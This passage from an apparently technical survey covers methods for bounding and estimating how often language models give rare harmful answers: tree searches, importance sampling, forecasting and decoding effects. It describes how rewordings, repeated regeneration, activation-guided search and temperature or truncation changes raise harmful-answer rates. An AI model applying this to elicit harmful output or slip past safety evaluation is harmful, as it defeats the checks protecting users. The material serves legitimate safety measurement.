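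The openings therefore contain information about what follows, and using a second judge makes shared labelling errors a less likely explanation. But a rank correlation tests only the order, so it would still be perfect if every bounded mass were a tenth of the true risk. The check also used only adversarial wordings, whereas the figures for the four models come from plain requests, where harm is much rarer.

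Filling a tree with two branches per node and eight levels takes 255 model calls. About the same number of calls could sample 32 openings of eight tokens, which would estimate a risk near 0.2 with a standard error of about 0.07. The tree has no sampling error in the part it covers, but the samples come from the whole distribution and leave no unknown mass.

### Searching for rare harmful answers

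A tree that keeps only the most likely tokens is poorly suited to finding harm that occurs once in a million answers. Nazeri and colleagues designed a search for such rare cases that uses the model's internal activations to decide where to look. Their search also needs a judge that, once it labels a text harmful, keeps that label however the text continues.

They first sample 64 harmful and 64 harmless example answers to the prompt from a model without safety restrictions. They average the internal activations for each group, and the difference between the two averages gives a direction associated with harm. The search then repeats these steps:

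1. Score every unexpanded prefix by how closely its activations match the harmful direction, add a bonus for short prefixes, and multiply by the prefix's probability.
2. Expand the prefix with the highest score and show the judge its 10 or 20 most probable continuations by one token.
3. If the judge labels a continuation harmful, add its probability to the bound and explore no further below it. Otherwise, add the continuation to the tree.

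This uses half of the budget. The other half goes to extending the most promising prefixes with the most probable next token at each step, until the judge flags the text or the text reaches the length limit.

The lower bound stays valid even if the activations are misleading, because they affect only the order of the search, and the sum includes only the probabilities of texts that the judge has labelled harmful. A poor direction wastes the search budget on harmless branches and gives a smaller bound. The bound never falls as the search continues.

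The sum must count each text only once, but the second half of the printed pseudocode does not remove a prefix after counting it. A program that followed the pseudocode literally would select the same prefix again, extend it, and add its probability a second time, which could push the total above the true value. One added line fixes this, and the program that Nazeri and colleagues ran presumably includes it.

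The next table gives results for requests about explosives, with a list of forbidden words as the judge. Each search had a budget of 1,000 tokens, the same as the sampling used for the upper bounds. Decoding chose among the ten most probable tokens at each step.

| Temperature | Phi-4, lower | Phi-4, upper | Llama 3.2 3B, lower | Llama 3.2 3B, upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 0.264 | 4 × 10^-19 | 0.038 |
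| 0.4 | 4 × 10^-34 | 0.264 | 2 × 10^-10 | 0.042 |
| 0.6 | 8 × 10^-23 | 0.264 | 8 × 10^-8 | 0.047 |
| 0.8 | 1 × 10^-17 | 0.264 | 6 × 10^-7 | 0.049 |
| 1.0 | 2 × 10^-14 | 0.264 | 4 × 10^-7 | 0.052 |

At temperature 1, the bounds for Phi-4 put the probability of a harmful answer between about one in 40 trillion and one in four, a range of 13 orders of magnitude. At temperature 0.4, the range is 33 orders of magnitude. The narrowest range in the table, for Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 0.8, still covers a factor of about 80,000.

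Much of the gap between the bounds comes from the upper bound, which for Phi-4 is based on only about a dozen sampled answers. Bringing it within a factor of ten of the lower bound at temperature 1 would require about 10^13 harmless answers in a row.

A lower bound can prove that a model is unsafe by a stated standard, but not that it is safe. If a developer allows at most one harmful answer in ten million, the bound for Llama 3.2 3B at temperature 0.8 is six times the limit, with no statistical uncertainty. The bound of zero for Phi-4 at temperature 0.2 means only that the search found no harmful answers within its budget.

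When every token is allowed, every text has some positive probability, so a tiny positive bound is unsurprising. These experiments allowed only 10 or 20 tokens at each step, so the positive bounds prove that some harmful texts remain possible under this restriction. Nazeri and colleagues also point out that the search produces examples for further safety training. In one experiment, it found an unlikely token, usually ranked in the top ten, after which the model produced harmful answers.

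### Why the lower bounds are so small

The bounds are very small even where harmful answers are common. In two further experiments with Llama 3.1 8B, sampling at temperature 1 did find harmful answers, so the two kinds of lower bound can be compared at the same token budget.

| Request and number of allowed tokens | Harmful share of samples | Lower bound from samples | Lower bound from the tree |
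|---|---|---|---|
| Robbery, 10 tokens | 8.6% | 0.024 | 4 × 10^-9 |
| Breaking into a network, 20 tokens | 10% | 0.027 | 6 × 10^-16 |

For the robbery request, the sampled bound is nearly six million times higher than the tree's. Although the sampled bound holds with 95% confidence rather than certainty, almost anyone would prefer it here.

The tree search gives poor estimates because it adds up the probabilities of specific wordings, and any long wording is improbable. If every token in a text has a probability of 0.8, the first 50 tokens together have a probability of about 0.00001. A budget of 1,000 tokens can follow only a few such texts. On the robbery request, the search would have to find about 20 million times as much probability to account for a risk of 8.6%. Sampling doesn't need to list the wordings, because any harmful text it draws counts as a hit.

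Partial trees work much better when the target is a particular text. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) measures how likely models are to reproduce passages from their training data with at most a few changes. Its program keeps about 20 of the most probable partial texts at each step, then adds up the probabilities of the final ones that are close enough to the original.

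For a passage from *The Great Gatsby* and Llama 2 7B, adding up continuations in part of the tree gave a lower bound of about 0.01 on the probability of reproducing the passage, which was 89% of the estimate from 10,000 samples. This took about as much computation as drawing 20 samples, too few for sampling to produce a hit. The method works because a memorised passage has one main wording, and each token is very likely given the ones before it. A similar tree could give a useful bound on the probability of leaking a known private document, but dangerous advice can be worded in far too many ways for this to work.

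### Lower bounds at different temperatures

The bounds in the table mostly rise with temperature, but they also depend on what the search happened to find, so they don't show that the risk rises too. For Llama 3.2 3B, the bound falls slightly between temperatures 0.8 and 1. For another request to the same model, about robbery, it goes from about 10^-6 at temperature 0.4 to 5 × 10^-8 at 0.6, back up to 9 × 10^-7 at 0.8, and down to 2 × 10^-8 at 1.

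The bound jumped even more for an explosives request to Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 1, it was about 10^-17 with ten allowed tokens and 2 × 10^-7 with twenty. The two settings define different chains, so the true risks may differ, but a factor of more than ten billion suggests that the ten-token search missed harmful continuations that the twenty-token search found.

If the lower bound is 10^-9 at one temperature and 10^-6 at another, the true risk could still be 1% at the first and 0.1% at the second. Proving that one temperature is riskier requires its lower bound to exceed the upper bound at the other. In these experiments the upper bounds are all above 0.03, while the highest lower bound from the tree is about 10^-6.

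A fairer comparison would pool the harmful texts found at all temperatures and recalculate the probability of each text at each temperature. This takes little computing, and once texts that extend others in the pool are removed, the sum at each temperature is still a lower bound. The comparison would show how temperature affects the pooled texts, but not the ones that every search missed.

### Adding up the harmless texts as well

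A program can also certify safety by adding up the harmless mass S, because h is at most 1 − S. Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) do this in *BEAVER* by always taking the most probable unresolved text. They expand it if it is unfinished, and otherwise the judge labels it. They stop when every unresolved text has probability at most ε, a chosen tolerance. They proved that no other order of expansion reaches that point with fewer model calls, because any method must expand every unfinished prefix above the tolerance, and theirs expands no others.

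The tests covered five open models, with 300 prompts per task and adversarial instructions added to each prompt. A prompt counted as risky if the lower bound on the probability of harm was above 10%, and as safe if the upper bound was at most 10%. In the toxicity test, answers ran up to 32 tokens and a classifier checked every prefix. For Alibaba's Qwen3 4B, the lower and upper bounds averaged 9% and 32%, and the program classified 54 prompts as risky and 142 as safe, leaving 104 undecided. For Google's Gemma 3 12B, the bounds averaged 68% and 97%, and the program classified 281 prompts as risky and 1 as safe, leaving 18 undecided. Each prompt took about two minutes.

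Wadhwa and colleagues report that this tree search certified up to 7.6 times as many risky prompts as sampling with the same budget. But their sampling method adds up the probabilities of the distinct answers it sees, so even ten different toxic answers barely raise the bound. One can instead count the toxic answers and compute an ordinary confidence interval. If seven of ten sampled answers are toxic, the risk is above 0.34 with 95% confidence, and generating the ten answers takes at most 320 tokens. The tree search used 595 model calls per prompt on Gemma 3 12B, so it doesn't save computation, but its bound holds with certainty.

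The same paper compares the most-probable-first search with a reimplementation of the search by Nazeri and colleagues. With matching budgets on 50 toxicity prompts, the most-probable-first search certified 8 prompts as risky for Qwen3 4B and 47 for Gemma 3 12B, while the reimplementation certified 6 and 20. The reimplementation certified none as safe because it gives only a lower bound on harm. However, a threshold of 10% favours a method that starts with the most likely texts. With a tolerance of 0.001, that method would not resolve any of the rare texts behind the Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B bounds.

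The bracket narrows slowly. For Qwen3 4B on toxicity, lowering the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.001 and then to 0.0001 reduced the average gap from 0.268 to 0.224 and then to 0.178, while the model calls per prompt rose from 82 to 561 and then to 4,068. If the gap kept shrinking by about 0.045 for every sevenfold increase in calls, closing it would take roughly ten million calls per prompt, even for answers of only 32 tokens. The bracket is narrow enough to test whether a risk exceeds 10%, but not whether it is below one in a million.

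Refusals can be especially hard to certify. Wadhwa and colleagues also tested a Qwen3 reasoning model, and in 301 cases its reasoning about a toxic prompt ended in a decision to refuse. The program certified the answer as safe in one case and as risky in nine. It left the other 291 undecided because a refusal can be worded in many ways, each with a probability below the tolerance.

Software that ends the answer at a refusal would avoid much of this problem, because one finished, harmless text would replace all the possible continuations, and its whole probability would go into S.

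## Estimating rare harmful answers by importance sampling

A partial tree gives a guaranteed lower bound on the risk, but the bound is usually far below the true value. A plain sample may contain no harmful answers if they are rare enough. Importance sampling draws answers from a different model that produces harmful ones more often, then weights them to correct for the difference between the models. The result is an estimate with statistical error rather than a certified bound.

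### Sampling from a different model

If the true risk is h, n ordinary answers contain nh harmful ones on average. The standard error of the estimated risk, as a fraction of h, is √((1 − h)/(nh)). *Path-ZVA* (2018), a paper on simulating failures in highly reliable systems, points out that this relative error grows without limit as h approaches zero. At h = 10^-5, reducing it to 10% takes about ten million answers. With 10,000 answers, the estimate is zero about 90% of the time.

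Let p(x) be the probability that the model writes the complete answer x, and let q(x) be the same probability for the other model, called the proposal. Importance sampling draws n answers from q. Each harmless answer counts as 0, each harmful answer counts as its weight p(x)/q(x), and the estimate is the average. Its expected value is

Σ q(x) × p(x)/q(x) = Σ p(x) = h,

where both sums run over the harmful answers. The estimate is therefore unbiased, meaning that it is right on average for any n. A program can compute the weights by running both models over the sampled text, since p(x) and q(x) are products of next-token probabilities.

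The derivation requires q to be positive for every harmful answer that the model can write. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) also requires q to be positive for harmless answers, which is stricter than necessary because harmless answers count as 0. If q is 0 for some harmful answers, the estimate is too low on average by the model's total probability of writing them.

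Suppose a model opens with a compliant phrase with probability 0.001, and a tenth of those answers turn out harmful, so the probability h of a harmful answer is 0.0001. The proposal opens compliantly half the time and otherwise behaves like the model. Then 5% of its answers are harmful, each with weight 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the estimate averages 0.05 × 0.002 = 0.0001, which equals h. With 1,000 samples, the standard error is about 14% of h. Plain sampling would need more than 500,000 samples to reach the same relative error.

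Suppose that one in 2,000 of the answers that open with a refusal also turns harmful later, which raises h to about 0.0006. A proposal that never opened with a refusal would still give 0.0001. A proposal that opened with a refusal once in a million answers would satisfy the condition on q, and its estimates would average about 0.0006 over enough runs, but almost every run would give about 0.0001 and show no sign of the error. A very low estimate can therefore mean either that harm is rare or that the proposal seldom produces the kind of harmful answer that the model produces.

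### The chain conditioned on harm

The best proposal writes only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the original model. This is the original chain conditioned on reaching the harmful set. *Efficient rare-event simulation for the maximum of heavy-tailed random walks* (2008) shows that the conditioned process is itself a Markov chain. Its probability of writing token v after the prefix s is

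p*(v | s) = p(v | s) × h(sv)/h(s),

where sv is the prefix s followed by v. The formula is Bayes' rule applied to a single token, and *Attention Meets Reachability* gives the same short proof for text that must obey a grammar. Mathematicians call the change from p to p* a Doob h-transform. The new probabilities add up to 1 because the average of h over the next tokens equals h(s).

In the first example, a model opened with a refusal 95% of the time and a compliant phrase 5% of the time, and h was 0.002 after a refusal and 0.6 after a compliant phrase. The conditioned chain opens compliantly with probability 0.05 × 0.6/0.0319, or about 94%. It opens with a refusal the other 6% of the time because some harmful answers begin with one.

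The weight of an answer sampled from the conditioned chain is the product of p/p* over its tokens. Each factor is h(s)/h(sv), so the intermediate values of h cancel, leaving h at the prompt divided by h at the final harmful prefix. Since h is 1 at that prefix, every sample has a weight of exactly h at the prompt. A single sample therefore gives the exact probability of a harmful answer, with zero variance.

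Computing p* requires h at every prefix, including the prompt, where h is the number we are trying to estimate. *Variational approach to rare event simulation using least-squares regression* (2019) calls the result "somewhat useless" for this reason. But a rough approximation to h can still produce a good proposal q. A supermartingale certificate has to satisfy its condition at every prefix, whereas an error in the approximate h only increases the number of samples needed, provided q gives nonzero probability to every harmful answer the model can produce.

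Importance sampling can require many samples. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, showed that in fairly general settings an accurate estimate takes about e^D samples, where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the ideal distribution from the proposal, a standard measure of how much they differ. If the proposal is the original model, D is ln(1/h), and the rule gives 1/h samples, in line with plain sampling. D also adds up over tokens, so long answers need more samples even when the two distributions nearly agree at each step. For example, a mismatch averaging 0.05 per token over 200 tokens gives D = 10, or about 22,000 samples.

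### Learning h, or sorting the partial answers

In *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2024) trained a function, called a twist, to approximate h up to a constant factor. Their program generates many partial answers in parallel. At each step it uses the twist to copy promising ones and drop unpromising ones, while tracking the weights. The best possible twists satisfy the same recursion as h. Bad twists make the estimate noisy but don't bias it.

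*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that avoids the training. It generates every token with the original model, pausing at intervals to group the partial answers by the model's internal activations or the judge's score. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations while preserving the group's total weight. For example, if 2 of 100 equally weighted partial answers look dangerous, the program replaces them with 50 copies in total, each with a weight of 0.0004, and keeps 50 of the other 98, each with a weight of 0.0196. This estimate also stays unbiased when the groups are chosen poorly.

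### Harm that appears only after many samples

Angell and colleagues first measured how much harm a large number of plain samples reveals. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without adversarial wording, and sampled 10,000 answers to each request at temperature 1.0. A small model fine-tuned as a judge scored the answers from 0 to 1, and a score of at least 0.75 counted as harmful. The table shows the share of requests with at least one harmful answer.

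| Model | One greedy answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The second and third models look equally safe under greedy decoding, but repeated sampling separates them by ten percentage points. A request with a 10^-4 risk per sample has a 63% chance of producing a harmful answer within 10,000 samples, so the last column gives roughly the share of requests with a risk at least that high. The shares would rise with more samples.

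The same arithmetic applies to a user who keeps pressing "regenerate". After k independent attempts, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 1 − (1 − h)^k, which reaches one half after about 0.69/h attempts. For h = 10^-4, that is about 6,900 attempts, which a script can easily make.

Angell and colleagues used a version of the same model, shifted towards unsafe answers, as the proposal for importance sampling. They chose this version with the cross-entropy method, which looks for the candidate closest to the ideal distribution. Ridder (2010) proved in *Asymptotic optimality of the cross-entropy method for Markov chain problems* that if the candidates include every possible set of transition probabilities, the closest one is the conditioned chain. A realistic family of candidates is much smaller, so its best member only approximates that chain.

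With 1,000 weighted samples per request, the estimates generally agreed with those from 10,000 plain samples. Angell and colleagues report that they needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples overall, and that 500 were enough to estimate risks of around 10^-4. They also estimated how often two of the models flatter the user or invent facts in response to harmless questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was greatest for flattery, the rarer behavior.

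The comparison can't validate much smaller estimates. One harmful answer in 10,000 gives a 95% interval from about 2.5 × 10^-6 to 5.6 × 10^-4, and Angell and colleagues left out requests for which plain sampling found no harmful answers. Some of their estimates are as low as 5 × 10^-12. An estimate that low could be correct, or the proposal could have missed the main route to harm, as in the example with late-turning refusals.

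Liu and colleagues tested the same method on Llama 3.1 8B with 1,024 samples per run. For requests about disinformation, harassment and illegal goods, its average over five runs differed from the plain-sampling reference by 31%, 44% and 129%, respectively. Twisted sequential Monte Carlo was off by 54%, 79% and 100%, and the best version of Liu and colleagues' own method was off by 14%, 16% and 26%.

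However, the reference risks were 2.6%, 3.8% and 0.25%, which are not very rare. Five runs of plain sampling with the same budget would typically have been off by about 9%, 7% and 28%, so none of the three methods had a clear advantage over it. In the first two categories, the shifted model produced harmful answers less often than the original, which suggests a poor choice of proposal. In a separate test on a tiny story-writing model, where the risk was about 10^-5, the best version of the new method needed a little under half as many samples as plain sampling.

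Angell and colleagues' method requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to a closed model. The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) requires only the text of the answers. They hold the decoding fixed, draw prompts from an artificial distribution and estimate how often a prompt causes extreme behaviour. They tested models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, but measured excessively long or repetitive answers, not harmful ones.

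### Rewording and unseen requests

An accurate estimate for one request may be far off for the same request in other words. Angell and colleagues had xAI's Grok 3 reword each of 309 requests 25 times, without instructing it to make the rewordings adversarial. The estimated risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request to Llama 3.1 8B, it rose from 1.4 × 10^-7 to 1.4 × 10^-3 under the most harmful rewording. For another, to Qwen2.5 7B, it rose from 2 × 10^-4 to 0.45.

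Picking the highest of 25 noisy estimates exaggerates the effect, so the researchers drew fresh plain samples for 100 requests. With 100 answers per request, the share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5 7B. The effect is clearly real, but some of it may come from changes in meaning, since at least one published rewording drops the user's admission that they want to trick someone.

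Because risk varies so much between requests, a developer also needs to know how high it might go among requests that nobody has tested. Let F(τ) be the share of requests whose risk is at most τ. Among n independent new requests, the chance that at least one has a higher risk is

1 − F(τ)^n.

If 1% of requests exceed τ, a batch of 100 has a 63% chance of containing at least one that does. Angell and colleagues estimated F from 30% of the reworded requests, and their predictions for the other 70% were close.

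They present this as an application of extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. But they explain in their appendix that the forecast uses the observed distribution instead of the theory's limiting formulas, so it can't predict a risk higher than any in the evaluation set. The random split also appears to have put rewordings of the same request on both sides, so the "unseen" requests were mostly new wordings of familiar ones.

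Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, extrapolated beyond the observed range. They measured the probability of a harmful output for each request in an evaluation set, took the ten highest, and fitted a straight line relating −log(−log p) to log n, where p is the probability for the riskiest request in n. For example, suppose p is 10^-6 for n = 100 and 10^-4 for n = 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n shrinks the exponent by a third, so the forecast for p is about 0.002 at n = 10,000 and 0.017 at n = 100,000.

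Of the misuse forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all settings, forecasts of the highest risk were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the simpler method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make a model look ready for release.

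Most of these experiments used the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a telling keyword within it, because a single run of the model is enough to compute it. This probability leaves out every other way to convey the same information. In a smaller experiment on Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled 100 to 500 answers per request and looked for the keyword anywhere in the text. The average error was only a factor of about 1.5, but so few samples can measure only fairly large risks. Jones and colleagues suggested importance sampling as a way to get realistic probabilities with less computation. Angell and colleagues offer their estimates for use in importance sampling, but have not combined the two methods.

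Both forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the tested ones. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens if users change how they ask. The rewording results suggest that a modest change could have a large effect.

### From a risk per request to a deployment

Suppose each request has a 10^-6 risk of a harmful answer and a service answers a million requests a day. The expected number of harmful answers is one per day. If the answers are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 10^-6)^1,000,000, or about 63%. Angell and colleagues approximate this chance by multiplying the risk by the number of requests, which gives 100% here, but the approximation is accurate only when the expected number is well below one.

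Liu and colleagues cite a report that ChatGPT receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, an average risk of 10^-6 per answer would mean about 2,500 harmful answers a day. Keeping the expected number below one a day would require an average risk below 4 × 10^-10.

The average alone doesn't show how the risk is spread across requests. An average of 10^-6 could mean that every request has that risk, or that one request in 100,000 has a risk of 10% and the rest have none. In the second case, finding the dangerous requests matters more than measuring the risk of ordinary ones precisely, but sampling typical traffic finds them slowly. Eshra and colleagues note that OpenAI's deployment simulation, which estimates how often a model misbehaves in realistic conversations, loses resolution when the behaviour is rare enough.

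### When the judge errs more often than the model

Every estimate in this section measures how often the judge labels an answer harmful. If the judge catches a share s of harmful answers and wrongly flags a share f of harmless ones, the measured risk is

s × h + f × (1 − h).

Suppose the true risk is h = 10^-5, and the classifier flags a fraction s = 0.9 of harmful answers and f = 0.001 of harmless ones. The estimated risk is then about 0.001, a hundred times the true risk, and 99% of the flagged answers are harmless. The missed tenth of harmful answers has little effect compared with these false positives. More samples or a better proposal would reduce the estimate's variance but not this bias.

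Over 10,000 samples, a judge that wrongly flagged just 0.0135% of answers would by itself give 74% of requests at least one "harmful" answer, which equals the figure for Llama 3.1 8B. If the judge's error rate were the same for every request, Olmo's 17.9% would limit it to about 0.002%. That limit may not apply to Llama, because the models write different text and the judge's error rate may differ between them.

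The agreement between the two kinds of estimate is some evidence that the flagged answers in plain sampling were not mostly refusals misjudged as harmful. A model shifted towards unsafe answers should seldom refuse, so importance sampling would usually have given much lower numbers if most of the flagged answers had been refusals. The agreement doesn't rule out false alarms on answers that comply but contain nothing dangerous, because the shifted model writes those too.

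Old samples can also mislead when the definition of harm changes. Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold after sampling from the story-writing model, which raised the true risk from about 4 × 10^-5 to 2.9 × 10^-4. Reusing the samples from the method of Angell and colleagues gave an estimate of 1.2 × 10^-4, less than half the true value, because the proposal rarely produced the milder text that now counted as toxic. Reusing samples from the weighted ensemble gave estimates within 15% of the reference, and within about 2% when the groups used internal activations.

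Showing that a judge's false-positive rate is below 10^-5 would require testing it on about 300,000 harmless answers without one false positive. It takes far less work for people to check the flagged answers and count only the ones they confirm. Importance sampling limits that work because a run of 1,000 answers contains at most 1,000 flags. The human check removes false positives, but harmful answers that the judge missed remain uncounted unless people also read a sample of the unflagged ones.

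## Temperature, truncation and other decoding rules

Each estimate and bound so far applies only to one decoding rule, because changing the rule changes the chain and therefore the hitting probability h. For example, a bound measured at temperature 0.7 does not apply to the same model at temperature 1.

*Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (2025) describes a decoding rule as a map from one next-token distribution to another. Four rules are common:

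- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token.
- Temperature τ raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. Values below 1 favour likely tokens, and values above 1 make the distribution flatter.
- Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, gives the others probability zero, and rescales.
- Top-p does the same with the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability is at least p.

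The last two are forms of truncation. As *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains, temperature alone leaves every token some chance of appearing, so developers usually combine it with truncation to avoid drawing from the long tail of improbable tokens.

Under greedy decoding, h is either 0 or 1, and the chain's single path may not lead to the outcome that is most probable under sampling. Suppose refusals always open with the same token, which has probability 0.4, while three tokens that open compliant answers have probability 0.2 each. Greedy decoding would always refuse, but 60% of sampled answers would open compliantly. *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety* (2026) tests 18 models at temperature 0 to separate each model's decision from sampling noise. This makes the models easier to compare, but it doesn't bound the risk under sampling. Angell and colleagues showed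 through repeated sampling that the gap between greedy and sampled results can be large.

### Risk can rise and then fall with temperature

Suppose a harmful text requires one unlikely step, with probability 0.1, followed by three likely ones, each with probability 0.9. Each step has one alternative, which leads to a harmless text.

| Temperature | Unlikely step | Each likely step | Probability of harm |
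|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.012 | 0.988 | 0.012 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.105 |
| High-temperature limit | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.0625 |

Raising the temperature makes the unlikely first step more likely and each of the other three steps less likely. If the first step has probability x, the probability of harm is x(1 − x)³, which is highest at x = 1/4. x reaches 1/4 at temperature 2, so raising the temperature further lowers the probability of harm.

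The peak moves to lower temperatures as the harmful text gets longer. With 20 likely steps instead of three, the probability of harm is highest at a temperature of about 0.73, where it is 0.018. It is 0.012 at temperature 1 and 0.0008 at temperature 2. But this calculation covers only one wording. Other harmful wordings gain probability as the distribution flattens, so the total risk should fall more slowly as temperature rises.

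If the first step had probability 0.6 instead of 0.1, lowering the temperature would raise the probability of harm, from 0.44 at temperature 1 to 1 under greedy decoding. For any prompt, h is either 0 or 1 under greedy decoding, so switching to sampling can only raise it if the greedy answer is harmless and can only lower it if the greedy answer is harmful. The average over a benchmark can therefore rise, fall or stay the same, depending on the mix of prompts.

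At very high temperatures, the result also depends on what the judge checks for. As temperature rises, the output approaches uniformly random tokens, which almost never form usable instructions. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a judge that only checks for one forbidden token would still flag about 0.26% of random 128-token answers.

### What truncation does to a harmful path

Truncation can make a harmful path impossible. Suppose a model opens with a refusal with probability 0.97 and a compliant phrase with probability 0.03. Top-p sampling with p = 0.95 keeps only the refusal, because its probability already exceeds 0.95, and gives the compliant opening probability zero.

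This protection can disappear suddenly. If the software applies temperature before truncation, as many programs do, the refusal's share shrinks as the temperature rises. It falls to 0.95 at a temperature of about 1.18, and just above that the compliant opening returns with a probability of 5%. A small change in the wording of the request could have the same effect. Because h can jump after a tiny change when truncation is used, it is unsafe to interpolate between two tested settings.

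Truncation can also make a harmful path more likely, because the probability of the removed tokens is redistributed among those that remain. Top-p with p = 0.95 keeps at least 95% of the probability at each step, so rescaling multiplies a token's probability by at most 1/0.95. Over 100 tokens, a path's probability can grow by a factor of at most (1/0.95)^100, or about 169. Since h is a sum over harmful paths, the same limit applies to h. An upper bound of 0.3% on h for the untruncated model would then guarantee an upper bound of only 51% for the truncated one.

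The actual increase should be much smaller, since many tokens are nearly certain. If one token has probability 0.99, top-p keeps at least 99% of the probability, and rescaling raises each kept probability by about 1% at most. If that holds at 90 of the 100 steps, the largest possible factor falls from 169 to about 4. Top-k gives a much weaker guarantee because it fixes the number of tokens kept, not their combined probability. With k = 50 and a nearly flat distribution over 50,000 tokens, top-k would multiply each kept probability by almost 1,000.

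Truncation can reverse which of two texts is more likely, as Gareev, Hofmann and colleagues point out in *Local and Global Decoding in Text Generation* (2024). Suppose a harmless text has probability 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14, a harmful one has probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, and truncation keeps the top two tokens at each step. If only two tokens are possible at every step of the harmless text, its probability doesn't change. If the top two tokens at the second step of the harmful text hold half the probability, renormalizing raises that step's 0.3 to 0.6 and the text's probability to 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18.

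This reversal comes from rescaling probabilities at every step. Gareev and colleagues compared this with removing the same tokens but rescaling only once, over all complete texts, which preserves the relative probabilities of the remaining texts. They proved that the divergence between the two methods can grow in proportion to text length. In their tests on small models, however, rescaling once usually produced worse text, so developers have little reason to switch.

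### How far a bound carries over to another rule

More generally, if the next-token distributions under two decoding rules are within total variation distance d of each other at every prefix, the hitting probabilities over L tokens differ by at most L × d. Total variation distance is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to the same set of tokens.

To prove this, we generate one answer with each rule, side by side. As long as the two texts are identical, we can link the random draws so that the next tokens also agree with probability at least 1 − d. The texts stay identical for all L tokens with probability at least (1 − d)^L, and identical texts get the same label. The hitting probabilities therefore differ by at most 1 − (1 − d)^L, which is never more than L × d. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proves the L × d bound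 by induction. *SimpleMark* (2026) uses the sharper bound to show how much a hidden watermark can change a generated text.

Both forms of the bound are loose for ordinary changes in decoding settings. In the four-step example, raising the temperature from 1 to 2 shifts each step by 0.15, so the sharper bound allows h to change by up to 0.48, but h changes by only 0.033. For top-p with p = 0.95, d can be as large as 0.05, and over 100 tokens the bound is 0.994, which is too close to 1 to be useful.

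*Tailoring Language Generation Models under Total Variation Distance* (2023) proves a bound that is easier to use because it averages over the texts one of the two chains generates, instead of taking the worst case at every prefix. For truncation, the distance at each step is the probability removed. A developer can estimate the bound by sampling answers, adding up the removed probability along each one, and averaging the totals. If truncation removes 0.1% of the probability per token on average, the two hitting probabilities over 100 tokens differ by at most ten percentage points.

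All these limits are absolute differences, so they are weak when harm is rare. If the risk under one decoding rule is one in a million, using it as an estimate for another rule with an error no larger than the risk itself would require an average distance below 10^-8 per token for a 100-token answer. Importance sampling can instead reweight old samples, but samples drawn with truncation contain none of the texts that truncation removed.

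### Harmful answers measured at different settings

According to *Register Shifts Break LLM Safety*, Huang and colleagues found in 2023 that changing only the decoding could move open models' safety rates from near zero to over 95% on the same prompts. Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly report much smaller effects between temperatures 0 and 1.

Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, tested nine open models on 989 adversarial prompts about financial misconduct. An answer counted as harmful if at least two of three language-model judges classified it as harmful. Between temperature 0 and temperature 1, the share of harmful answers rose in eight of the nine models, but the average change across all nine was only 1.1 percentage points. The exception was Qwen3 8B, where the share fell from 86.7% to 84.2%. For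 Nemotron Nano 9B, it rose from 79.1% to 84.1% at temperature 0.5, then fell to 82.5% at temperature 1.

With 989 prompts, chance moves a single figure by about one percentage point, so most of these changes mean little by themselves. However, the rate rose in eight of nine cases, which suggests a small upward tendency. The differences between models were far larger, with harmful shares at temperature 0 ranging from 53% to 92%. Greedy decoding produced harmful answers to most of these prompts, so sampling could lower the rate further than it could on a benchmark where models usually refuse.

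In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) used plain harmful requests and switched truncation off, so temperature was the only decoding setting that varied. Larsen gave 876 requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled every answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Between temperature 0 and temperature 1, the share of requests whose five answers did not all get the same label rose from 5.1% to 23.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 4.9% to 12.6% for Gemma 3 12B.

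Yet full compliance was least common at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that the answers may have become less coherent. The two results are compatible in any case, because disagreement between seeds depends on how many requests have an h well away from 0 and 1, while the compliance rate is the average h across requests. As the temperature rises, some requests that always produced the same outcome, whether compliance or refusal, begin to produce both.

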